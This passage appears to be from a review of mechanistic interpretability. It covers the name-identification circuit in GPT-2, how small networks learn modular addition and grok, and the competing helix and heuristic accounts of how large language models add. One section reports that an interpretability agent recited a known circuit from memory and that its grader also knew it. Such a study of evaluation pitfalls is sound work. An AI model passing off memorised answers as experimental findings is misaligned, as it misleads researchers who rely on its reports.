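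A model can choose the right name without checking which name is repeated. Suppose one head adds the names in the first two positions and a second head subtracts the name in the third. For "Mary John John", this gives Mary + John − John = Mary. Much of what Adhikari measured fits this method. The first head attended to the first two positions whatever the names were, and the second attended mainly to the third. A model trained without position information reached only about 70% accuracy.

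Adhikari also reports that the second head attends, on average, to whichever of the first two names is not repeated. A head in a one-layer model can't do this by comparing names, because its score for a position depends only on the token and position there. For a given pair of opening names, it must split its attention between them in the same ratio whichever name comes third. The average pattern must therefore come from how much attention goes to the third name instead of the first two.

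The perfect score is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because every training batch contained all 60 sequences. Adhikari didn't test the models on new names or longer sequences.

A two-layer model with one head per layer worked more like GPT-2 small. At the third name, the first head's attention depended on which earlier name that name repeated, and the second head then used the result. Accuracy collapsed when Adhikari removed the first head's output from the second head's queries or values, but fell by only about 27% when he removed it from the keys. GPT-2 small also links heads through queries and values. Its S-inhibition heads receive the duplicate signal through their values and affect the name movers' queries.

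Both the toy models and GPT-2 small therefore copy the candidate names and suppress the wrong one. The toy models have no backup heads and no second route through induction heads. Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be more complex than a task requires because the models have to do many other things. The backup and negative heads are good candidates for this extra complexity, since the 13-head circuit did well without them. Finding the repeated name is probably necessary, because names occur at different positions in GPT-2's 15 templates and subtracting whatever is in the third position wouldn't work.

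In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested all 16,384 combinations of GPT-2's 14 most influential heads. They replaced the heads' outputs at the last token with outputs from a sentence that repeats the other name. Replacing three S-inhibition heads was enough to make the model prefer the other name in more than 90% of cases. The experiment tests which heads carry the choice between the names, and the model still needs the other heads to act on that choice.

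### The same heads name the colour of an object

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, first found the name circuit again in GPT-2 medium, a larger version of the model. They then looked at a task with no names in it. The prompt mentions a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of the pencil. (An example question with its answer comes first.)

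The model again detects a repeated word, here "pencil", and uses mover heads to copy an answer from the prompt. But now the repetition shows which answer to choose rather than which to avoid, and a different group of heads replaces the S-inhibition heads in passing on this information. Among the most important 2% of heads for each task, 25 of 32 (78%) were the same.

GPT-2 medium always named one of the three colours but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours, and the model's one negative mover was mostly inactive. When Merullo and colleagues forced these four heads to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes.

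This change tests whether the parts of the circuit interact as expected. It isn't a practical way to improve the model, because someone has to know the right answer before making it. Changing only the three inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as they do with the wrong name. Changing the negative mover provides weaker evidence, because that head lowers the logit of any word it attends to.

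### Sentences that break the rule

Choosing a name by ruling out repeated ones fails when both names are repeated, because none are left. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on sentences like "Mary and John went to the park. Mary was tired. John gave a book to", and it preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary sentences. An extra mention of John instead of Mary did not cause a similar rise in errors.

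The model still got most of these sentences right, which the three-step rule can't explain. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) studied similar sentences in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The full model's logit difference was 2.12 with one extra mention of Mary and 1.23 with two. Surprisingly, the original circuit did better on its own, with 2.72 and 3.17.

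This happens because researchers isolate a circuit by ablating everything outside it. The original circuit includes the path from the second "John" to the duplicate-token heads, but no such path from an extra "Mary", because ordinary sentences don't repeat that name. The ablation therefore hides Mary's repetition, and the circuit suppresses only John. In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads attends about equally to the two repeated names.

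Nainani and colleagues then added 10 missing connections to the original 110, and the same 26 heads reproduced 77% of the full model's logit difference on sentences with one extra Mary. The model therefore seems to use the same heads but to suppress both names, to different degrees. Two of the S-inhibition heads still attend mostly to John. The model also does better when the right name comes first, and one previous-token head strongly favours whichever name came first. Exactly how the model decides between the names is still unknown.

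Some failures vary with the object in the sentence and are unrelated to repetition. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, gave GPT-2 small 300 sentences and counted an answer as correct only if the right name came next. When the object was "the keys", the model failed on 42 of 45 sentences. With the other seven objects, such as a book or a drink, it failed on 19 of 255. A feature associated with cryptographic keys was active in the failed cases, but removing it didn't help.

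These failures may not all be wrong names, because any other word also counted as a failure. For example, "John gave the keys to" could easily continue with "the". Wang and colleagues compared only the two names, so their measure would not detect such continuations. These continuations may also explain an odd result from Mueller and colleagues, who found that GPT-2 small gave the right name in 92% of their sentences, while Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model, did so in only 71%.

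### How fine-tuning changes the circuit

In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small on the name task, which means they trained the existing model further on new data. The logit difference was 11.56 after three passes through the data and 26.83 after 100.

The model mostly did this by strengthening the heads it already had. After 100 passes, the original circuit accounted for all but 0.41 of the new circuit's logit difference. Some new heads took on existing roles, and at least one backup name mover became a regular one. The negative name movers also grew stronger, even though they reduce the model's preference for the right answer. This would make sense if they act as counterweights that become more active as the signal they oppose grows.

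Chhabra and colleagues also trained the model on wrong answers. In one version, the last word was a random name that didn't appear earlier in the sentence. After three training passes, the model gave "Mary" a logit of 21.7 in a sentence about John and Mary, but it gave "Elizabeth" 21.4 and several other absent names nearly as much. The name movers could no longer copy the right name, and most of the damage was within the original circuit. When they retrained the damaged model on correct sentences, the original mechanisms returned after a few passes.

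### AI agents can recite the answer

This circuit is too well known to be a good test of whether an AI system can discover circuits. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model. The agent designs experiments and explains what each head does, and its explanations of six circuits often matched the published ones.

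But when they asked Claude about the name circuit without any experiments, it listed the heads and their roles from memory. It got the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads and the four induction heads right, but added two wrong heads to the duplicate-token group. GPT-5, which graded the explanations, also showed signs of knowing the circuit.

To test whether the agent used its experimental results at all, Haklay and colleagues mixed them with randomly shuffled ones. The agent's accuracy hardly changed until the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, and then it fell sharply. The agent therefore needed some real evidence, but its accuracy with fewer shuffled results could have come from memory or from patterns still visible in the data.

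Published explanations aren't always a reliable standard to check against either. Researchers had labelled one head in another model's name circuit a previous-token head, but on 150 pieces of ordinary text, it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

### Which steps pass the renaming test?

The steps that detect repetition mostly pass the renaming test. On repeated sequences of random tokens, two of the three duplicate-token heads were among the three heads in GPT-2 small that attended most to earlier copies of the current token. The previous-token heads and two of the induction heads also behaved as expected. The third duplicate-token head did not, but on ordinary text it attends to an earlier copy when the repeated token is a name.

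A position signal doesn't depend on what a token means, and a signal to avoid a token can apply to any token. The final copying step isn't limited to names either. Most of the name movers and backup heads also raised the correct token's score on the random sequences, and in GPT-2 medium many of the same heads copy colours.

The rule for choosing the candidates is harder to state without human concepts. "Store" and "drink" also occur only once in the sentence about Mary and John, so "output whatever is not repeated" is too broad, and the rule has to be limited to names. A list of names would be enough to state it, but only human custom explains which words belong on the list.

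Wang and colleagues' tests don't explain how the model predicts that a name should come next. The researchers ablated heads by replacing their outputs with averages over sentences that had the same grammar but different names. These averages remove information about which name to choose, but they can keep the information that a name should come next.

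## How do small networks learn modular addition?

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because the hours start over after 12. In modular terms, 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. Addition modulo 113 works the same way on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. For example, 50 + 80 is 130, which is 17 more than a full turn, so the answer is 17.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small transformer does modular addition. Their model has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It receives two numbers and an equals sign, and must output the sum modulo 113. Each number is a separate token, so nothing in the input indicates that 18 comes after 17. The researchers trained the model on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

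### Turning numbers into angles

The model places the numbers on a circle and adds their angles. At frequency $k$, the number $a$ has the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$. At frequency 1, the numbers go round the circle in order, about 3.2° apart, which puts 50 at 159.3° and 80 at 254.9°. These add up to 414.2°, or 54.2° past a full turn, which is the angle of 17.

The model stores each angle as its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. Two identities from trigonometry then give the cosine and sine of the sum:

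$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

A third identity scores each candidate answer $c$:

$$\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc$$

The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others. The model's logit for $c$ is roughly a weighted sum of these scores at frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

A single frequency always ranks the right answer first, but the margin can be tiny. At frequency 1, 18 is next to 17 on the circle and scores 0.998. At frequency 40, consecutive numbers are 127.4° apart, so 18 scores only −0.61, but now 65 is next to 17. Each frequency has different near misses, so a sum over several frequencies leaves the right answer well ahead. With equal weights, the scores for 50 + 80 are:

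| Candidate | Frequency 1 | Frequency 40 | Sum over the model's five frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (right) | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.998 | −0.61 | −1.97 |
| 65 | −0.89 | 0.998 | 2.14 |
| 33 | 0.63 | −0.52 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer has a higher sum than 33 does. To make 17 a hundred times as probable as the most likely wrong answer, a model would have to multiply the scores by about 3,000 if it used only frequency 1, but by about 2 if it used all five frequencies.

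### Does the model really do this?

A Fourier transform splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. If the model represented numbers by arbitrary vectors, its embeddings would contain a mixture of all 56 possible frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found only six of substantial size, and later parts of the model used five of them. The weights from the MLP neurons to the logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of those five frequencies.

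$\cos w(a+b)$ or $\sin w(a+b)$ explained 93–98% of the variance in the MLP's activity along each of these directions. For 433 of the 512 individual neurons, a formula with sines and cosines of a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance. Replacing all 433 with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%.

Ablation gave the strongest evidence. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten directions from the MLP's output, the loss rose to 5.27 nats, which is worse than the 4.73 nats of a model that gives every answer the same probability.

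These results establish the MLP's inputs and outputs but provide less evidence about how its neurons multiply sines and cosines. Later researchers disagreed about that step.

### Grokking

The model reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs early on, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low and rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking". According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

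Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished model used, so they could check when during training it had started using them. They tracked this with two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies are kept in the logits, and it measures how good the general solution is so far. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs with those frequencies removed from the logits, and it measures how well the model does by memorisation alone.

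Together, the measures divide training into three phases. Up to epoch 1,400, the model memorised the training pairs. From then until epoch 9,400, ordinary training and test loss barely changed, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the model was already switching to the general solution. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, it shed what it had memorised, and test loss suddenly dropped.

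These measures can't forecast grokking in a new task, because someone has to understand the finished circuit before defining them.

Weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks all weights a little at each step, seems to drive the switch from memorisation to the general solution, which fits the training pairs with smaller weights. Barez and colleagues describe a theory by Varma and colleagues in which the two solutions compete on this basis. The theory correctly predicted that a network can also lose the general solution after learning it, or stop at partial test accuracy.

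Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested the role of weight size directly in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. Networks generalised when the overall size of their weights had fallen to a particular value, and holding the weights above that value delayed grokking without preventing it. Controlling weight size changed the delay about 19-fold, compared with about twofold for the learning rate.

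Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or some similar constraint, but *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyzes a model in which delayed generalisation can occur without it. Grokking also depends on scarce data. With enough training pairs, training and test loss fell together.

### The Pizza procedure

To multiply a sine of one number by a cosine of another, a transformer can use attention, because attention weights computed from one token scale what the head copies from another. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, took this option away. Some of their models, trained on addition modulo 59, always paid the same attention to both numbers. These models could only average the two points on the circle before the MLP:

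$$\tfrac12 (E_a + E_b) = \cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

Here $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the two points. For a given sum, all the midpoints lie on one line through the centre, so the possible answers divide the disc into slices, like a pizza. The MLP then doubles the angle, and the score becomes

$$\Big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\,\cos w(a+b-c).$$

Zhong and colleagues named this procedure Pizza and the one described by Nanda and colleagues Clock. Their scores differ only in the first factor, which depends on how far apart the two numbers are. For 50 + 80 modulo 113, this factor is 0.67 at frequency 1 and 0.37 at frequency 40. It shrinks every candidate's score by the same proportion, so 17 still has the highest score, but by a smaller margin.

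The factor is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, as is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the two pairs have different sums. Using several frequencies helps because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. A Pizza model got 32.8% of sums right when the researchers kept only one of its circles, and 91.4% when they kept three.

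They used two measures to tell the procedures apart:

| Measure | What it tests | Pizza example | Clock example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | how much the right answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference, relative to its variation overall | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetricity | how similarly the logits respond to small changes in the two embeddings | 99% | 33% |

Zhong and colleagues also trained models that blended constant attention with ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention increased, the learned algorithm changed fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, with wider models changing at a higher share. Many models fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer models had embeddings that formed clean circles, and how the others add is still unknown.

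### How the neurons double an angle

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained how the MLP does its part in models with constant attention. Each neuron has a main frequency and a phase $\phi$, which sets the angle it responds to most. Its output weights have the same frequency and twice the phase. The neurons' phases are spread around the circle, so adding up their outputs is like estimating the area under a curve with many thin rectangles, one per neuron. The exact area is

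$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\Big[\cos\Big(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\Big)\Big]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac23\cos w(a+b-c),$$

where ReLU is the function that turns negative values into zero. In the model they studied most closely, the neurons' sum was within 3–5% of this area on average. They also examined 150 other models. In 100 of the 151, the input and output frequencies matched for every neuron, and in those the error was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

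The Clock formula nevertheless explains 98% of the variance in these models' logits, compared with 86% for the Pizza formula. Yip and colleagues traced this difference to a weaker second wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. Its contribution is proportional to $-\cos w(a-b)\cos w(a+b-c)$, which adds most to the correct answer's logit when $a$ and $b$ are opposite each other on the circle and the Pizza score vanishes. A model can therefore follow the Pizza steps and still produce Clock-like logits.

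He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same doubled phases in two-layer networks without attention, in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. They trained a network with ReLU activations to add modulo 23, then replaced ReLU with other functions. The network still got every sum right with $|x|$ or $x^2$, but only about 4% with $x$ or $x^3$, the accuracy of random guessing. Doubling the phase apparently requires an activation function with an even component, meaning one that has the same value at $x$ and $-x$.

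Suppose a network uses $x^2$ as its activation function and has neurons for every frequency, with evenly balanced phases. When it adds $a$ and $b$, it provably gives the right answer the highest logit, and gives $2a$ and $2b$ about half as much. For 50 + 80 modulo 113, the right answer is 17 and the runners-up are 100 and 47.

Which frequencies a network uses depends largely on chance. Before training, each neuron contains a random mixture of all of them. He et al. showed that the frequency that starts out largest and has the best-aligned input and output phases grows fastest and comes to dominate the neuron. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) uses the statistics of the training data to explain why training favours waves at all.

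### One procedure or two?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that Clock and Pizza are versions of one procedure, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a number below 15 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 4 when divided by 5. The first remainder narrows it to 2, 5, 8, 11 or 14, and the second narrows it to 4, 9 or 14, so the number is 14.

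Since 113 is prime, this kind of split can't be exact, but each frequency still narrows down the answer. For 50 + 80, frequency 40 favours 17, 65, 82, 0 and 34, which are neighbours on its circle. Other frequencies favour other groups, and only 17 is at the centre of all of them.

This also explains why so few frequencies are enough. McCracken and colleagues proved a formula which implies that, for addition modulo 113, four random frequencies have at least an even chance of scoring the right answer above all others by a tenth of the maximum score. For addition modulo a million, 12 are enough. But the account fits both procedures partly because it is so general, and it does not settle how networks carry out the step on which the procedures differ.

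Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined that step by looking at the inputs to the MLP neurons. In a Clock model, these inputs should form a ring, because only the angle of the sum matters. But in the Clock model that Zhong and colleagues published, they formed a filled disc, as in the Pizza model. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

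This leaves most of Nanda and colleagues' evidence intact, because the numbers still start on circles and the logits are still sums of cosines. But it challenges the idea that attention has already added the angles before the MLP. The two published models still differ in how much their logits depend on the distance between the numbers. The second wave that Yip and colleagues found shows one way a network could start from midpoints and end up with little of this dependence.

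A network without attention that receives the two numbers side by side can keep their angles separate in its first layer, instead of starting from midpoints. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained such networks with many different learning rules. All the rules that led to grokking produced the same Fourier procedure, with no sign of Pizza, but the number of neurons involved varied, so the size of a circuit is little help in identifying its algorithm. Standard training effectively used about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first layer. Giving every neuron a learning signal of equal strength raised the number to 254, while test accuracy fell slightly, from 99.8% to 97.6%.

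*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a transformer that multiplies using a similar method of adding angles, by working with exponents.

### Looking up a variable, then adding

In *Assign and Add* (2026), Exoo, Bietti and Sous combined modular addition with the copying mechanism from the earlier sections. Their two-layer transformer reads assignments such as c = 1, b = 17, a = 42 and then has to compute a sum such as b + 19 modulo 59, which is 36. They held out about 30% of number pairs from training, whether the numbers were written directly or assigned to variables. If 1 + 3 was held out, for example, the model also never trained on c + 3 when c was 1. Some variables never appeared in one of the two places in a sum.

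The first layer copies each variable's name to the number assigned to it, much as a previous-token head does. It also copies the names in the sum to the equals sign. In the second layer, a modified induction head attends from the equals sign to the numbers whose stored names match, and passes those numbers to the MLP for addition instead of predicting them as the next token. If the sum already contains numbers, the head attends to those.

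The MLP receives nearly the same input for "3 + 4" as for "b + 4" when b is 3, so one addition circuit serves both. Exoo and colleagues tested it alone on every pair of numbers, and it got 99.94% of the sums right. The full model got 99.4% right on held-out pairs and 99.6% on variables in unfamiliar places.

The model first learned to add plain numbers, within about 5,000 steps. It then abruptly learned to look up variables between steps 5,300 and 5,400, when attention began to reach the right assignments. But it still failed when b was the second item in a sum, where b had never appeared in training, and it improved on these sums only after step 14,500. A lookup rule should work for any variable name, so the circuit did not fully pass the renaming test for much of training. The detailed analysis covers only one training run, although a second run showed a similar delay with a different variable.

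## How do large language models add?

Ordinary addition differs from the modular addition of the previous section because the answer never wraps around. A large language model also learns to add from general text, using the same weights it uses for everything else. Two studies of nearly the same open models reached seemingly opposed conclusions. One was that the models add with trigonometry, much like the small networks. The other was that they have no general algorithm and combine many simple rules of thumb.

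Both studies gave the models prompts like "37+48=" and took the next token as the answer, so the models could not write out intermediate steps. Each number was a single token, so its digits were not separate in the input. The models were released between 2021 and 2024, and researchers chose them because their weights are public. Their error rates help explain the mechanism but are not evidence of how well current models add.

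### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. They first looked at how GPT-J represents single numbers. A Fourier transform of the residual stream after the first layer showed strong components with periods 2, 5 and 10. The vectors for two-digit numbers also varied along a nearly straight line, in order of size.

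A circle combined with a line makes a helix, like a spiral staircase that turns once per period while it climbs. The proposed formula for the vector of a number $a$ has four circles and one line:

$$h_a = C\,\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\Big], \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100,$$

where $C$ is a matrix fitted to the model. The choice of periods was partly a judgement. Kantamneni and Tegmark included 100 because its wave was large and because our number system is decimal, and the wave with period 2 showed up when they analyzed 360 numbers but not when they analyzed 361.

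They therefore used activation patching to test whether the model relies on the helix. For example, they might run "12+48=" and replace the vector at "12" with the one the formula gives for 37. If the formula keeps what the model needs, the logit of 85 should rise. The table shows the average rise at the best layer of GPT-J, for addition and four other tasks:

| Vector patched in | a + b | a − 23 | a ÷ 5, rounded down | a × 1.5 | Solve x − a = 0 |
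|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 8.34 | 7.45 | 5.48 | 7.86 | 6.70 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 7.05 | 4.55 | 5.16 | 4.56 |
| Principal components | 6.13 | 6.16 | 5.24 | 6.65 | 4.77 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 | 2.93 | 4.55 | 4.84 | 2.98 |

The principal components are the nine directions in which the vectors vary most, so this baseline has as many dimensions as the helix. The helix does better than the baseline on addition and subtraction but worse on division, multiplication and the equation. GPT-J's number vectors must therefore contain something else that the model uses for those three tasks.

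Control experiments support the claim that the model uses the helix for addition. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, and one fitted to 80% of the numbers also worked for the other 20%. Removing the helix directions hurt performance about as much as removing the whole vector.

These waves also appear outside arithmetic prompts. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) trained probes on numbers in ordinary sentences about subjects such as medicine and cooking. Probes are small classifiers that read information out of a model's activations. In six models from three families, probes built from sine waves usually identified the number with more than 90% accuracy.

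### From two helices to one

GPT-J has 28 layers, numbered from 0. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe its addition in four steps:

1. The vectors at the tokens for $a$ and $b$ contain their helices.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy both helices to the final position.
3. The MLPs in layers 14–18 turn them into a helix for $a+b$.
4. The MLPs in layers 19–27, with a few more heads, read that helix and raise the logit of the answer.

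Patching 20 of the 448 attention heads had 84% of the effect of patching them all. Eleven of the 20 carried the helices for $a$ and $b$, five wrote the finished sum to the logits, and only four did both, so most of the adding must happen in the MLPs.

GPT-J could still answer 80% of the prompts when all but about 1% of its neurons were replaced with averages. The inputs to the remaining neurons rose and fell with $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, most often with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Replacing these inputs with fitted waves and lines preserved roughly three quarters of the performance. Neurons up to layer 18 depended mainly on $a$ and $b$, and later ones mainly on $a+b$.

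Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock procedure, after the one proposed for small networks, but they couldn't isolate the multiplication of sines and cosines that defines it. There is strong evidence that the models represent $a$, $b$ and their sum on circles, but only weak evidence that they compute the sum by this multiplication. The helix for $a+b$ also had a smaller causal effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama's gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two computed values, allow it to add in other ways as well.

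The numbers already lie along a line, but a preliminary test suggests that the line is too imprecise for addition, which may explain why a model would also use circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line that matched GPT-J's number vectors almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.997$) and added numbers by adding positions along it. For answers below 100, this gave the right sum less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. On a circle of period 10, neighbouring numbers are 36° apart, so small errors do less harm.

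### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) started from the neurons instead. They studied all four basic arithmetic operations with numbers up to 300, most closely in Llama-3-8B but also in Llama-3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

Activation patching identified a circuit for addition in Llama-3-8B that needed only six attention heads, together with the MLPs. One head copies the first number to the final position, another copies the second number, and a third copies the operator. Probes could read the answer at the final position from layer 16 onwards.

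The circuit's average faithfulness was 0.96 over the four operations and 0.97 for addition. This score depends on how close the right answer's logit is to the highest logit, so a circuit can score well even when a wrong answer has a slightly higher logit.

In each layer from 16 on, the 200 most important neurons, about 1.5% of the total, were enough for high faithfulness. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of numbers and saw recurring patterns. Some neurons fire when a number or the result is in a certain range, others when it leaves a certain remainder after division, and others when its digits match a template, such as a 6 in the tens place. A few fire when the two numbers are equal. Neurons that respond to the result usually raise the logits of matching results, while those that respond to one number often pass information to later neurons.

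An automatic procedure assigned 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation to at least one such heuristic. It compared the prompts that activated a neuron most with those a heuristic should cover, and a 60% overlap was enough for a match. The candidates included many ranges, remainders and digit templates, so the 91% figure means only that most neurons have a recognisable pattern, which may not describe them exactly.

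Two ablation experiments tested whether the heuristics matter. In the first, Nikankin and colleagues switched off every neuron of one type, such as those for an even first number, and compared accuracy on prompts that fit the pattern and prompts that didn't. Accuracy fell more on the prompts that fit, where it dropped by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%. The model still answered most of these correctly, so no single heuristic was essential.

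In the second experiment, the researchers listed the heuristics that should apply to each sum and switched off the neurons that best matched them. This lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons for heuristics that didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The researchers could therefore use only the numbers in a sum to predict which neurons it depends on, which is the best evidence that the labels are meaningful.

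The sums that Llama-3-8B got wrong had more neurons with matching heuristics, on average, than the sums it got right. Nikankin and colleagues had expected the model to fail when too few heuristics applied. Instead, the matching neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total when the model failed.

### Working out 37 + 48 both ways

On the helix account, GPT-J adds the angles of 37 and 48 on each circle:

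| Period | Angle of 37 | Angle of 48 | Angle of the sum | Answers that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | odd numbers |
| 5 | 144° | 216° | 0° | multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 288° | 180° | numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 133.2° | 172.8° | 306° | 85 and 185 |

The straight-line part then rules out 185. No step carries a 1 from the units to the tens, because the circle of period 100 adds the full numbers at once.

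As in the previous section, we can score each candidate by taking the angle between it and the correct answer on each of the four circles, then adding up the cosines. With equal weights for the circles, 85 scores 4, while 84 and 86 score 1.12. But 75 and 95 each score 3.81, because they are at the same angle as 85 on three of the four circles. A noisy version of this procedure should therefore make errors of exactly ten, and GPT-J does. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were ten too low and 27.9% were ten too high.

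Forgetting to carry would also produce answers that are ten too low, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found that these errors were not significantly more common when the last digits add up to ten or more. They attribute the errors to the last step, in which the model turns the helix into logits. The logits for the possible answers rise and fall with a period of ten and tend to be slightly higher for smaller numbers, which would explain why answers that are too low are more common than answers that are too high.

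On the heuristic account, 37 and 48 activate many neurons that each know a little. Two real examples from Llama-3-8B are a neuron in layer 16 that responds to a first number below 50 and one in layer 17 that responds to numbers with remainder 2 after division by 5, as 37 has. Neurons for the result then vote. As an invented example, suppose that three of them fire and that each adds the same amount to the logits of the answers it favours:

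| Candidate | Between 80 and 110 | Ends in 5 | Remainder 1 after division by 3 | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 95 | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| 97 | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| 115 | no | yes | yes | 2 |
| 84 | yes | no | no | 1 |

None of the three rules can add, but 85 is the only number that satisfies all of them.

### Do the two accounts conflict?

Much of the conflict disappears when we ask how a neuron could detect a remainder. Suppose a neuron reads the circle of period 5 for the sum $n$, subtracts a constant and turns negative values into zero:

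$$\text{ReLU}\Big[\cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{5} - 0.31\Big]$$

For a multiple of 5, such as 85, the cosine is 1 and the neuron's output is 0.69. The cosine is 0.309 for 84 and 86 and −0.81 for 83 and 87, so the output for all four is zero. The neuron's input is a Fourier feature, and its output is a heuristic that identifies multiples of 5 perfectly. The same method gives "ends in 5" from the circle of period 10. On the circle of period 100, a wave that peaks at 95, with 0.58 subtracted, gives "between 80 and 110" (and also between 180 and 210). The same model could therefore look like a bag of heuristics to a researcher who plots single neurons and like a helix to one who fits the whole residual stream.

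In Llama-3.1-8B, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found neurons that fit both descriptions. They identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, which form separate clusters. Each cluster computes the sum for one period, and each neuron writes to the circle whose period matches its own pattern of activity. (The model also uses these neurons for questions about months and weekdays, which a later section covers.)

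Feucht and colleagues also found that the sum has its own representation at this point. They searched for a small part of the residual stream that they could swap between prompts to change the answer predictably. Before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap the inputs separately. After it, they could no longer do so cleanly, but they could swap the result with nearly 100% success. This supports the claim that the model forms a representation of $a+b$ and then uses it, even in the Llama family, where Kantamneni and Tegmark's evidence was weakest.

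The match isn't complete. Feucht and colleagues had to make the circles ten times larger than normal to change the answer by setting them directly, which suggests that later layers also use other information. Some heuristics also don't fit the helix. Anything computed only from circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100 repeats every 100 numbers, but Nikankin and colleagues found a neuron in the subtraction circuit that responds to multiples of 8, and remainders after division by 8 or 3 don't repeat every 100 numbers. They accept that the models use Fourier features but consider them only part of a larger mechanism.

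The two studies also looked at different sums. GPT-J's number vectors change abruptly at 100, and Kantamneni and Tegmark used only numbers below that. Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 300, so only about one in nine possible pairs has both numbers below 100. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right in the first study and 23% in the second, which also used a simpler prompt. GPT-J could use a tidy mechanism for small sums and a patchier one for larger sums.

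The remaining dispute is partly about what to call an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues use the word for a method that would work for any numbers, like column addition. A bag of heuristics is still an algorithmic circuit by the first section's broader definition, because ranges and remainders are quantities. This holds even if the circuit takes hundreds of rules to describe and sometimes gives the wrong answer.

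### Splitting the sum into digits

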